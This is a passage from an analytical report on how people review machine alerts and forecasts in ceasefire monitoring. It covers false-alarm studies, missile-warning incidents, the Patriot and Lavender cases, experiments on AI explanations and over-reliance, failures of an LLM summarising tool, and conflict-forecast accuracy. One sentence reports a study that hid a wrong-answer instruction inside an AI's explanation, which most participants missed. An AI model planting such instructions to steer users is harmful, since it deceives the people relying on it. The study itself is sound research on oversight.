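Most of the drop in precision follows from the smaller share of real alarms, so it is weak evidence that false alarms cloud people's judgement. If the second group had passed on real and false alarms at the same rates as the first, its precision would have been roughly 31% to 39%, depending on which reported averages one starts from. Both groups also judged about three-quarters of all alarms correctly.

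The experiment is better evidence that false alarms slow people down. Participants in the group with more false alarms spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alarm, compared with 15.6 seconds in the other group. They may have seen too few real alarms to learn what one looked like, or worked harder to verify alarms from a source that seemed unreliable. *Cry Wolf* (2020), a paper on the alarms used in the experiment, reports that there was no time limit, so participants could take longer. For analysts on a fixed shift, longer checks leave less time for other work. If a ten-minute check took 40% longer, the three ceasefire analysts would complete 77 checks a day instead of 108.

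The experiment lasted only an hour in a computer lab, so it cannot show what happens near the end of a night shift, and nobody seems to have repeated it with working analysts. People may also start missing real events only when these are extremely rare. An earlier study of fraudulent emails, cited in the paper, found this effect only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

The same paper describes research showing that when a system gives people too little information to check whether its alarms are right, they tend to accept every alarm or ignore every alarm, both of which are quick. A reviewer who has good evidence but no time to look at it is in much the same position.

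### False missile warnings

Some reviewers have made correct decisions in minutes, with far more at stake than a ceasefire report. In 1979 and 1980, the joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) issued several false warnings of a Soviet nuclear attack. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that land-based missiles would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines less.

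On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass attack got into NORAD's live display. Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account in *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. Officers at two other command centres noticed discrepancies within a minute, and an emergency conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment, which may have come later than the conference's. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard, had taken off by the end of the episode.

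On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing zeros with twos in the messages that NORAD sent to other command posts. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives the timeline. The screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, the command ordered its crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the attacks shown differed between command posts. It still took about half an hour to end the alert. When the fault recurred three days later, NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays.

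The officers could decide quickly because they already had the evidence that contradicted the warning. The satellites were designed to detect the heat of a rocket motor and the radars to detect the missile itself, so a single fault was unlikely to cause errors in both. The absence of a signal was strong evidence, as it was for the stations that recorded no signal in the nuclear-test network, because working sensors would have detected a real attack of that size.

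The duty officers also had plenty of practice. Hart and Goldwater report that from January 1979 to June 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or equipment changes, almost seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats. Only four incidents in 1979 and 1980 went to the next level, which brought in senior commanders, and none reached the level that would have brought in the president. Bomber crews could also start their engines without committing anyone to an attack, which left time to check.

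These incidents are evidence of a high *H*, the chance of rejecting a false alert, but they provide no evidence about *F*, the chance of rejecting a true one. No attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every warning would have had the same perfect record. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first.

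The Soviet case is less reassuring. Early on 26 September 1983, at a time of high tension with the West, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at a missile-warning bunker near Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). A satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov judged the report false in less than five minutes, "largely on a guess", according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. An alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, so he was probably not the only person who could have stopped a mistaken response.

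Petrov had much weaker evidence than the Americans. Ground radar showed no missiles, but it could not detect any beyond the horizon, so at first this meant little. He relied on his knowledge that the system had flaws and his belief that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. That was good reasoning about the most likely kind of attack, but it could have led him to dismiss a small real one. Podvig (2025) cautions that there are almost no documents on such incidents and that most of what we know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

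### Patriot batteries and Lavender

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The software had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a radar-homing missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which operators would have had no time to examine each target. Instead, the batteries engaged nine missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

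With so few missiles among so many aircraft, even very accurate software would have raised many false alerts. If it mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alerts, roughly the number of real missiles. The Army had in effect decided how much review the operators could do when it designed the system for a different ratio of missiles to aircraft.

The operators also had little information they could use to challenge the software. MIT Technology Review reported that their screens displayed the computer's conclusions as icons. The radio signals that should have identified friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as they had in many exercises, and the links to other radars were weak. The board published no decision times, so we can't tell how long the operators had. Extra seconds would have helped only if the operators could have used them to get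 better information. The board recommended giving operators more control, but also repairing the identification system and sharing more data between units.

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Lavender, the Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza, and comes from Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). One unnamed source said that, early in the war, they personally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. Abraham also reported that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind the software's choice. Fortune (2024) reported that other unnamed sources said Lavender's list once held as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew the system was only about 90% accurate. Fortune said it could not verify their accounts.

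The Israeli military replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that the military also described the system as a tool for managing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think the media reports were probably incorrect. The reply and the allegation could both be true, because the reply describes what the rules required and the allegation describes what a particular officer did. Logs of how long analysts spent on each target and which files they opened would help settle the matter, but none seem to be public.

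If the source's account is accurate, the review could hardly have caught the errors that mattered. Confirming that a target is male would expose a mistake if the software had picked a woman, but not if it had picked the wrong man. Giving the officer ten minutes per name would change little unless the officer spent that time examining the intelligence, and it would require far more staff. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and almost 6,200 hours at ten minutes each.

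The table compares the cases.

| Case | Time | Independent evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | 30 minutes or less to impact; judged false in about six | Satellites and radars that were working and showed no attack | Fighters took off, but nuclear forces stayed off alert |
| NORAD, June 1980 | The same time to impact; doubts within minutes | The same, plus screens that disagreed | Bomber crews started engines but did not take off |
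| Petrov, 1983 | Judged false in under five minutes | Radar that could not yet have seen the missiles | Petrov dismissed the alert |
| Patriot, 2003 | Not published | Unreliable identification signals and weak links to other radars | Three allied crew members died |
| Lavender | About 20 seconds, by one source's account | Intelligence files that officers reportedly did not have to open | Disputed |

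The American officers did well with very little time because they could compare the warning with independent sensors at a glance, so the number of minutes does not by itself explain these outcomes. After the June alerts, commanders required the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the crews. A ceasefire mission could likewise save its reviewers several minutes per alert by putting the matching camera footage and patrol notes on the same screen.

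### Do ceasefire monitors face such deadlines?

A monitor often has a third choice besides accepting or rejecting an alert. Monitors can usually delay a report, mark an explosion as unconfirmed or publish a correction. An officer deciding whether to fire has fewer options, because waiting too long when the missile is real may be fatal, and firing at a friendly aircraft can't be undone. A false report can still do harm, however. In the dispute with Cambodia described earlier, Thailand acted the same day, so a correction the next morning might have come too late.

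Ceasefire missions also have less reason to let the person who judges an alert decide on the response. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping these jobs separate even for nuclear attack, where combining them might save minutes. A ceasefire reviewer only has to establish whether a shell landed, and can leave others to decide whether to protest or counterattack. The jobs are no longer separate if an army connects the alerts directly to its guns, because a report then becomes part of a decision to fire.

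Monitors mostly have longer deadlines than the people in the missile cases. The OSCE mission in Ukraine issued its main report daily and published faster ones only for urgent events, such as the fighting around Mariupol. Warnings to civilians are the closest match to the missile cases. They are useless if they arrive after the shells, so a mission may have to send them unreviewed. Reports for the public record can wait for review, as they do on the nuclear-test analysts' ten-day schedule.

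A later deadline gives a patrol time to reach a crater or a satellite time to pass overhead, but it does not give three analysts more working hours per alert. At the lower threshold in the example, they would fall behind by 477 alerts every day, and after a month more than 14,000 would be waiting. In most ceasefire monitoring, reviewers would therefore have to hurry because of the number of alerts, as they apparently did with Lavender, and not because of an approaching missile. A mission can ease this pressure by hiring people, raising the threshold or grouping alerts. If forty shells land on one village in ten minutes, a reviewer can examine them as a single incident, although one wrong decision would then affect all forty.

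The ten minutes allowed for a proper check was an assumption. A mission could measure the time needed by running the offline exercise described earlier under several time limits. Suppose reviewers rejected 30% of false alerts when they had one minute per alert, 60% with three minutes, 80% with six and 82% with twelve. The next table applies those rates to the 1,080 minutes the three analysts have. It assumes that when they can't check every alert, they pick at random, and the rest go into the report unchecked.

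| Minutes per alert | False alerts rejected (*H*) | Removed at the higher threshold, of 99 | Removed at the lower threshold, of 495 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 | 149 |
| 3 | 60% | 59 | 183 |
| 6 | 80% | 79 | 122 |
| 12 | 82% | 41 | 62 |

With these figures, six minutes is the best choice at the higher threshold, and the review removes four-fifths of the false alerts. At the lower threshold, the best choice is a hurried three minutes, and 312 false alerts still get through. The mission would also need to record how many true alerts its reviewers rejected at each time limit, because people in a hurry may reject alerts about real attacks.

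## Do explanations, source data and training help reviewers find errors?

More time helps a reviewer only if the screen shows something useful. It can show an explanation, meaning the reason for the software's score, often as highlighted pixels or words. It can show confidence, the software's own estimate of how likely the alert is to be right. It can also show the underlying evidence, such as the video, recording or original post. The software that may have made the mistake produces the explanation and the confidence estimate, but not the evidence.

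### A quarry blast mistaken for mortar fire

In a hypothetical case, a microphone near a ceasefire line picks up a quarry blast, and the software raises an alert for mortar fire with 91% confidence.

| What the reviewer sees | What it could reveal | What it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation: a highlighted pulse on the sound trace | Whether the software reacted to the bang or to something irrelevant, such as radio interference | That a quarry made the pulse, since the highlight is in the right place |
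| Confidence: 91% | How closely the sound resembles the mortar fire in the training data | Whether the training data included any quarry blasts |
| Evidence: the full recording and a camera's footage | A warning siren a minute before the bang, and dust rising from the quarry | Whether somebody fired a mortar at the same moment |

The confidence figure can also go out of date. Suppose the developers tested the software during heavy fighting, when 10% of all signals were explosions, and 91% of the alerts marked "91%" were correct, or odds of about 10 to 1. If a ceasefire then holds and only 1% of signals are explosions, the odds that the same sound is an explosion drop to about 0.9 to 1, or 48%, but the screen would still show 91%.

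A second source can expose the mistake, but only if the same event is unlikely to cause an error in both sources. On the quiet night in the earlier example, the software raised 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones. Suppose the mission keeps only the alerts that a second sensor confirms, and this sensor also detects 95% of explosions. About 90 correct alerts remain. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the second sensor repeats 5% of the false alerts, and precision rises from 16% to 78%. If it repeats half of them, precision is only 27%, and if it repeats them all, 15%.

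A second microphone running the same software would probably repeat the quarry mistake. A camera is a better choice because fog and darkness spoil its pictures but not the microphone's recordings. Even so, using a different kind of sensor does not guarantee independent errors, since software that treats every column of dust as a shell impact would make the same mistake at the quarry.

People may be reassured when sources agree, whether or not the agreement is informative. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined separate assessments of photographs and specifications. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants followed the AI more often when they saw that the assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement had no effect. They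 couldn't have known that agreement was uninformative, and it would have been good evidence if the sources had been independent. But a reviewer who reads "confirmed by two sensors" may relax even when the same quarry has caused a false reading in both. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

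### What the experiments on explanations found

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether explanations add anything to a confidence figure. People judged beer reviews or book reviews, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer.

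Although the averages were similar, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and, for the beer reviews and the law questions, hurt them when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people working alone could correctly judge the reviews that the AI got wrong. This suggests that highlighting a pulse in the quarry alert would do little harm to a reviewer who knows what a quarry sounds like, but could persuade one who doesn't to accept the alert.

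Bansal and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, showing people the case for a second answer, but it did not significantly improve accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two best answers helped people on the 46 questions the AI got right, but gave no significant benefit on the 76 it got wrong.

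Explanations helped more when they made the AI's answers easier to check. In Vasconcelos et al. (2022), *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, an AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze and was right 80% of the time. Highlighting the AI's path made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but only in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because following them was also hard. When the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

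However, every wrong path in these mazes went through a wall, so the explanation always exposed the error. In the quarry example, highlighting the pulse does not expose the error, because the software has misinterpreted what the pulse means. A more useful screen would open the full recording at the pulse and show the minutes before and after it, along with camera footage from the same time.

Newer studies have compared explanations directly with sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered yes-or-no questions with help from a language model that was wrong half the time. In the table, *H* is the share of the model's wrong answers that people rejected, and *F* is the share of its right answers that they rejected.

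| What came with the answer | *H* | *F* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% |
| An explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Links to sources | 32% | 27% |
| Both | 23% | 20% |

*H* is below *F* in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own. An explanation lowered both rates because people accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Links alone improved both rates, raising *H* and lowering *F*, but adding an explanation to the links removed most of the gain in *H*. Explanations did help, by accident, when they contradicted the model's own answer. People got 30% of those questions right, compared with 17% when a wrong answer came with a consistent explanation.

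The source links would probably have helped more if participants had used them more often. They clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and 189 of the 308 never clicked one. Those who clicked caught 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% for those who didn't, but the difference may be because careful people click more.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence inside the tool instead. Their 208 participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research, and could open two documents on the same screen. This time 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants declined to use 64% of wrong verdicts and 27% of right ones, a *d′* of about 1.0, against roughly 0.4 for the Allegheny hotline workers. The comparison favours the participants, because asking for more research is easier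 than overruling a machine.

This result partly revises the earlier finding that explanations make people accept more errors. When participants could read the evidence themselves, the type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they used a wrong verdict. But explanations did make participants less likely to open every document. About 56% did so with an explanation, compared with 83% without one.

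People may not read an AI's explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside an AI's explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. In every such case the AI agreed with what the participant had already chosen, so they had little reason to read on. A reviewer who already believes an alert has just as little reason to study its explanation.

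Most of these participants were members of the public doing online tasks for pay, so trained reviewers might behave differently. Bansal and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to experts in high-stakes fields such as medical diagnosis.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers can also examine the evidence and record their own judgement before they see the alert. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People looked at a photograph of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, helped by an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

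On the meals that the AI got wrong, people without any AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion at once did so 8% of the time, and people using the slower versions, which made them think first, did so 27% of the time. The slower versions therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost with AI on those meals. Across all meals, both groups with AI did equally well, and better than people working alone.

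Rejecting a wrong suggestion is also easier than finding the right answer. In the slower versions, people avoided the AI's wrong ingredient 52% of the time, but about half of those choices were still wrong. Similarly, a ceasefire reviewer could keep a false report of mortar fire out of the record without working out that the sound came from a quarry.

Participants found the slower designs more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them than the ordinary version, so the designs' reputation for being unpopular is only partly deserved. However, participants who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A mission that chose its alert screen based on reviewers' preferences could easily pick the one that misleads them most.

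People who make their own judgement first can still be swayed by the machine's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates from tissue samples and then saw an AI's. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, whether or not this improved their own, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure. A reviewer who measured a direction of fire of 40 degrees and then saw 60 degrees on the alert might report about 50, which neither measurement supports. The mission should keep the reviewer's first judgement on file and pass large disagreements to another reviewer.

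Seeing the alert first can also make reviewers too decisive. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which people withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. Ceasefire monitors can mark an explosion as unconfirmed, which is often right when the camera was offline. They are more likely to do so if they have to choose between "attack", "no attack" and "unclear" before they see the alert's label, such as "mortar fire".

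### Training, practice and loss of skill

Training can cover how the software works, the area and its languages, or the mistakes the software tends to make. There is less evidence on each of these than on explanations.

Technical training could teach a reviewer that 91% confidence does not mean a 91% chance of an attack on a quiet night. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with the most AI background made better use of the AI's advice than people with little. But they already had that background before the experiment, so we can't tell whether a course would have the same effect.

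Reviewers with local knowledge may have evidence that isn't on the screen. A reviewer from the district knows where the quarry is, and one who speaks the dialect may see that a post about a "massacre" describes a football match. It is less clear how much this knowledge helps people catch a machine's errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people who evaluate tutoring feedback with an AI's help, notes only that reliance on AI may vary with expertise in the task.

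Practice on known machine errors is more promising, provided that people find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. It compared each human–AI pair with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and measured the difference in standard deviations. When people got explanations but never learned the right answers, the pair did worse by 0.31. When people got both, the pair did better by 0.30, but the 95% range ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no benefit.

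Only ten of the 74 studies had any conditions with such feedback, and none assigned it at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Bansal's participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and explanations still gave them no overall advantage. Feedback may be necessary for explanations to help, but it doesn't seem to be enough. Berger and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance on a simulated control task. An explanation of weaknesses is closer to what a monitoring mission would want to teach.

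Ordinary monitoring is a poor way to learn to spot errors. A reviewer who accepts the quarry alert may never learn that it was wrong, or may learn it weeks later, after hundreds of other alerts. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. A mission could instead let reviewers practise on past alerts whose causes it has established, and show them the answer after each one. The set should include plenty of real attacks, because trainees who see only false alerts will learn to reject everything.

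We know little about loss of skill because the typical study in the same re-analysis lasted a single session of about 30 tasks, far too short to show whether people get worse after a year of checking a machine's work. Mitchell and colleagues plausibly argue that they do, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in ceasefire monitoring.

A mission could measure it by giving its reviewers a set of recordings without alerts every few months and calculating what share of the explosions they find. If the share falls, the mission could have them work one shift in ten without alerts. In the earlier staffing example, the three analysts would then do about 11 fewer full checks a day, out of 108, but they might also find explosions that the software missed.

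### When a language model writes the alert

Some alerts are written summaries rather than scores. A language model can produce one from hundreds of news items and field reports, and the reviewer then has to judge it without having read those sources.

GANNET SituationHub, a tool for aid organisations, works this way. It retrieves passages from a store of documents, and a language model writes a situation report from them. Mahanta and Johnson, in *Beyond the algorithm*, describe several of its failures on behalf of the tool's developer, Data Friendly Space:

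- After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, the tool took in government propaganda that resembled ordinary crisis reporting. The Myanmar Information Management Unit noticed it during a manual review, and staff removed it.
- The tool cited a document by UNICEF, the UN children's fund, but the information came from a similar report about Cameroon, because of errors in how the system had labelled its documents.
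- In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, it merged information about Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how severe conditions in Gaza were. The developers reconfigured it to report on each governorate separately.

To its credit, the developer published these cases, but it gives no error rates, so we can't tell from them how often reviewers catch such mistakes or how many they missed.

Reviewers need a different check for each failure. They could catch the UNICEF error by opening the cited document, which did not match the summary. Opening the propaganda would not help, because the summary could match it perfectly. The reviewer would need to know the outlet or have an independent report. In the Gaza case, every sentence could be accurate and properly sourced, so a reviewer would have to know the two territories well enough to see that an average of them describes neither.

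A model's own account of its reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached its answer. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, cite research showing that such accounts often leave out what determined the answer. They also make a more basic objection to human review, based on policing. A person can usefully review a risk score by adding context that the model lacks. But a language model that summarises case files is doing the analyst's own job, so a reviewer can find an error in the summary only by already knowing the correct analysis or working it out. A reviewer who already knows the analysis doesn't need the summary, and working it out is the task the tool was supposed to save. An organisation can therefore save time only by checking less thoroughly.

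The argument holds for a reviewer who must guarantee that a long summary is accurate, complete and fair. But it assumes that checking takes as much work as writing, and often it takes less. Suppose a model condenses 200 field reports into 20 factual claims, each linked to the passage it came from. Reading all the reports at three minutes each would take ten hours, while checking every claim against its passage at two minutes each would take 40 minutes.

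This check finds claims that the sources don't support, but not important facts that the model left out. To look for omissions, the reviewer could spend another hour on 20 of the 200 reports, picked at random. If the model had left out something important from ten of the reports, this sample would include at least one of them about 66% of the time. If it had left out a single report of a massacre, the sample would have only a 10% chance of including it. Sampling over several days is therefore a good way to discover that a tool regularly drops a certain kind of news, but it can't be relied on to show that today's summary is complete.

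An alert about one incident is much easier to check. If a model reports an attack on a village on the basis of three social media posts, the reviewer can read all three in a few minutes. The reviewer should also find out whether the posts have a common origin, because three posts repeating the same rumour are no better evidence than one. It helps to read the posts before the model's report. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people AI summaries of product reviews and the reviews themselves. The summaries had more influence on people who saw them first, and participants often underestimated that influence.

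Reviewers who try to check everything in a short time may achieve little. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline cases.

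GANNET's developers similarly favour a light review for background information, which can catch only obvious errors, and a closer one for anything that directly affects policy or the distribution of aid. This is difficult because somebody has to know in advance which passages will matter. Relins and Birks give the example of a routine summary of an incident report, which seems unimportant until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. In a ceasefire mission, a background line about "sporadic shelling" could become an accusation once a government quotes it. The mission could reduce this risk by labelling lightly reviewed passages and requiring a full source check before anyone uses them in a public report or a complaint to either side.

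## Can a reviewer challenge a forecast of violence?

A reviewer can challenge a forecast of violence, though there is no crater or recording to examine because the violence hasn't happened. If software puts the risk of violence breaking out in a province next month at 20%, the reviewer can check the data behind the forecast, look up how similar forecasts turned out, point to a recent change that the data don't include, or question how high the risk should be before anybody acts.

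### What a quiet month can tell you

Suppose the month passes without fighting. This would happen 80% of the time if the risk was 20%, as forecast, and 95% of the time if it was only 5%. A quiet month is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under the lower figure, so it is very weak evidence against the forecast.

A group of forecasts is easier to test than a single one. If the software gave each of 14 places a 20% risk of violence and none occurred in any of them, the forecasts were probably too high, because correct forecasts would have this result only about 4% of the time. This calculation assumes that the 14 cases are independent. Repeated forecasts for one country are not independent, because a 12-month forecast that developers renew every month shares 11 months with the previous one.

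A successful warning can also make a good forecast look wrong. Suppose 20 places each have a 30% risk of violence, so about six outbreaks are expected. If mediators respond to the warnings and prevent three, the forecasts will look twice as high as they should have been. Checking only the places where nobody intervened would also be misleading, because diplomats presumably go where they expect the worst. GESDA's *Predicting the onset of armed conflict*, from a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, notes that a published prediction can influence events through public sentiment or government decisions. It could make violence more likely, for example if a government responded by arresting opposition leaders.

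At present, prevention probably distorts the record only a little. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) think forecasts can more realistically help organisations limit the consequences of violence than prevent it. Storing food and medicine near a likely front line does not stop the fighting, so the forecast can still be tested.

### How three systems make their forecasts

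Three well-known systems publish regular forecasts. Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) lead the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). Economists in Barcelona and Cambridge run ConflictForecast. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes it in detail. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world, runs the Conflict Alert System (CAST) and explains it in its *CAST methodology*.

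| System | What it predicts | How far ahead | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS | Deaths in armed conflict, by country and, in Africa and the Middle East, by squares about 55 km wide | Month by month, up to three years | Past violence, geography, population, climate |
| ConflictForecast | The chance of any deaths, the chance of armed conflict, and deaths relative to population | The next 3 or 12 months | Past violence and news topics |
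| CAST | The number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians, by province and country | Six periods of four weeks | Past violence, peace agreements, political institutions, infant mortality |

ConflictForecast sorts more than 6 million news documents into 15 topics, based on which words tend to occur together, and calculates how much of each country's news belongs to each topic. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, then uses these shares and the country's history of violence to produce one risk figure. Each month the developers retrain the model on all the data available so far. They test it by having it forecast past months using only the data available at the time.

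A forecast given as a single number may not show a reviewer how likely different outcomes are. In an example adapted from Hegre and colleagues, an average forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120. VIEWS therefore invited researchers to predict the whole range of possible outcomes, and 13 teams took part.

For May 2025, ACLED (2025) forecast 14,583 violent events worldwide and published a watch list of places. Its forecasting system, CAST, publishes a high and a low figure alongside its main forecast. CAST bases these figures mostly on how large its model's errors would have been in the same province in the past. A province that has been quiet since 2018, when CAST's data begin, will therefore tend to have a narrow range until the first attack.

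UN bodies and governments develop such systems or add forecasts from VIEWS to the dashboards they consult for decisions. At a European Union workshop described in *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025), officials explained that the EU's diplomatic service and the European Commission's research centre identify countries at risk and then write joint analyses of them to guide early action. In a survey for the workshop, most policymakers said they regularly used quantitative data, but few had adopted AI tools. They lacked access and training, and worried about the quality of the data. Such officials may be more likely to overlook a forecast than to accept it without challenge.

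### How accurate are they?

Overall accuracy is a poor guide because violence is rare. Hegre and colleagues report that 87% of country-months (one country in one month) have no recorded conflict deaths, and that the figure for the 55 km squares is 99%. Escalation is uncommon even in active wars. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection* (2026) tests language models on 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. In 21% of them, deaths over the next 14 days were more than 30% above the earlier two-week level. A program that always predicted "no escalation" would have been right 79% of the time but missed every escalation.

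Outbreaks are hardest to predict in countries that have long been at peace. For armed conflict within 12 months, ConflictForecast can catch just over half of all outbreaks with a precision above 80%. When a country has had more than five years of peace, precision falls to about 20%, even at a threshold that catches only 20% of outbreaks. Out of 50 such outbreaks, the system would catch 10, miss 40 and raise about 40 false alerts. Its alerts would still be right several times more often than random picks, since the base rate is only a few per cent. A reviewer can expect about four out of five of these alerts to be wrong, but most alerts for countries with recent fighting to be right.

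Researchers keep finding that forecasting systems are much better at identifying where violence is likely than when it will begin. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, an older study, used two decades of unusually detailed data from Colombia and Indonesia, and its models reliably identified lasting hot spots but predicted new outbreaks poorly. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, explain that this happens because past violence is often the only detailed and fast-changing information available.

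A forecast of no change is hard to beat. In an earlier VIEWS competition, most models did worse than that forecast on common measures. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that some models beat the baseline, but predicts a limit to how accurate any of them can become. The newer models by Mittermaier and colleagues outperformed almost all their benchmarks in forecasts up to a year ahead. They did best in comparisons limited to countries and years with violence, while simple benchmarks had an advantage in countries that stayed peaceful.

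Forecasts based on past violence can also spread the risk too widely. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS with another model, ShapeFinder, along the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares and ShapeFinder in 8, but only 7 squares had that many, so at least 12 of the 19 VIEWS predictions were wrong. The comparison covers one border over six months, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

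A reviewer also needs to know what an accuracy figure means. An undated profile of VIEWS on the website of the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation claims that the system correctly predicts 95% of country-months in conflict "with only 35% false positives". If this means that the system wrongly flagged 35% of peaceful country-months, about 29% of its alerts would be correct, assuming that 13% of country-months have conflict. If it means that 35% of the alerts were false, 65% would be correct.

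### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% risk happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other risk level. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, because someone who gave every province the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell you which provinces were most at risk.

The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell risky places from safe ones:

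Brier score = (1/*n*) × the sum of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the forecast risk from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose that fighting breaks out in one of ten provinces, and that four forecasters made these predictions:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for every province | 0.090 |
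| B | 50% for two provinces, including the one with the outbreak, and 0% for the rest | 0.050 |
| C | 0% for every province | 0.100 |
| D | 90% for the same two provinces as B, and 0% for the rest | 0.082 |

B's error is 0.5 in two provinces and 0 in the others, so its score is (0.25 + 0.25)/10 = 0.05. If the same pattern continued for many months, A and B would both be well calibrated, but B would be far more useful. D picked the right provinces but was overconfident, since only half of its 90% forecasts came true. D still scores better than A, so a reviewer can't judge calibration from the Brier score alone.

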